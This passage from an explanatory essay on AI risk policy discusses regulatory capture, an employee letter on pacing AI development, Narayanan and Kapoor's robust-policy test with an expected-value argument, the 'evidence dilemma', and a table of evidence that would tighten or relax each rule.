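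David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control. This is a reasonable worry, because large companies can bear fixed costs such as testing more easily, but it concerns who benefits and doesn't affect the size of the risk. Amodei wants a law partly because his company won't do all this by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's position as accepting embedded evaluators on its own but insisting that the rest apply to the whole industry.

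In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Having such tools doesn't commit anyone to using them. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary could still sign if they think the chance of needing one is high enough to justify preparing for it. The main objection is that a government with the power to slow AI might use it badly, which is also a prediction that needs evidence.

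### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. Protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and strengthening defences against cyberattacks would be useful even if AI posed no danger of extinction.

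One of their readers replied that such policies should also have to help if the risk is high. The two requirements work well together. If a policy is better than doing nothing by a when AI is safe and by b when it is dangerous, its expected advantage is

(1 − p)a + pb

If a and b are both positive, the whole expression is positive for any value of p. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.01% and someone with a p(doom) of 90% can then support the same policy.

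But the first requirement rules out any policy that fails at the lowest estimate, however well it does at higher ones. In the worked example, conditional development loses 10 compared with proceeding if AI is safe and gains 920 if it is dangerous. The loss of 10 makes it fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, although it has the higher expected value whenever p is above 1.1%. Their test would also rule out most insurance, because the buyer loses money if nothing goes wrong.

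Passing both tests doesn't show that a policy is sufficient either. A measure passes if it gains 1 if AI is safe and 5 if it is dangerous, but someone who thinks the danger is 30% likely has good reason to want more. The advice is a sound way to choose what to do first while people still disagree, but using it to limit what governments may ever do means assuming that the probability of danger is close to zero.

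### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the latest edition, current systems can't yet pose a full risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. A government that waits until systems can pose that full risk would have little time to prepare.

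Companies and governments can reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which evidence would change a rule. The table lists possible examples for each policy above.

| Policy | Evidence for tightening it | Evidence for relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds for weapons | Novices using a model get much further in controlled trials | They do no better than novices with a search engine |
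| Anthropic's threshold for research speed | Progress keeps accelerating with the same staff and computing power | Extra staff or computing power explains the increase |
| Company ratings of "low" | Monitoring misses a serious incident | Monitors catch nearly all the misbehaviour that outside testers plant |
| Numerical limits | Reviewers find a flaw in the safety calculation | Developers can measure and predict failures as nuclear engineers do |
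| EU code of practice | A model approaches the next risk tier sooner than expected | Better tests justify a smaller safety margin |
| Amodei's waiting period | Serious problems often appear after 90 days | Repeated waits find nothing that earlier tests had missed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's test | Warning signs make a negligible risk hard to defend | A measure's everyday benefits turn out smaller than its costs |

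Evidence for tightening a rule can come quickly from a single incident, but evidence for relaxing one usually builds up slowly, and a clean record may mean only that the tests are poor. People who worry about AI should therefore say in advance what would persuade them to drop a restriction, or the restriction may last long after the reason for it has gone. Sceptics who want to wait should likewise name the warning sign that would persuade them to act, and check that it would come early enough to be useful.
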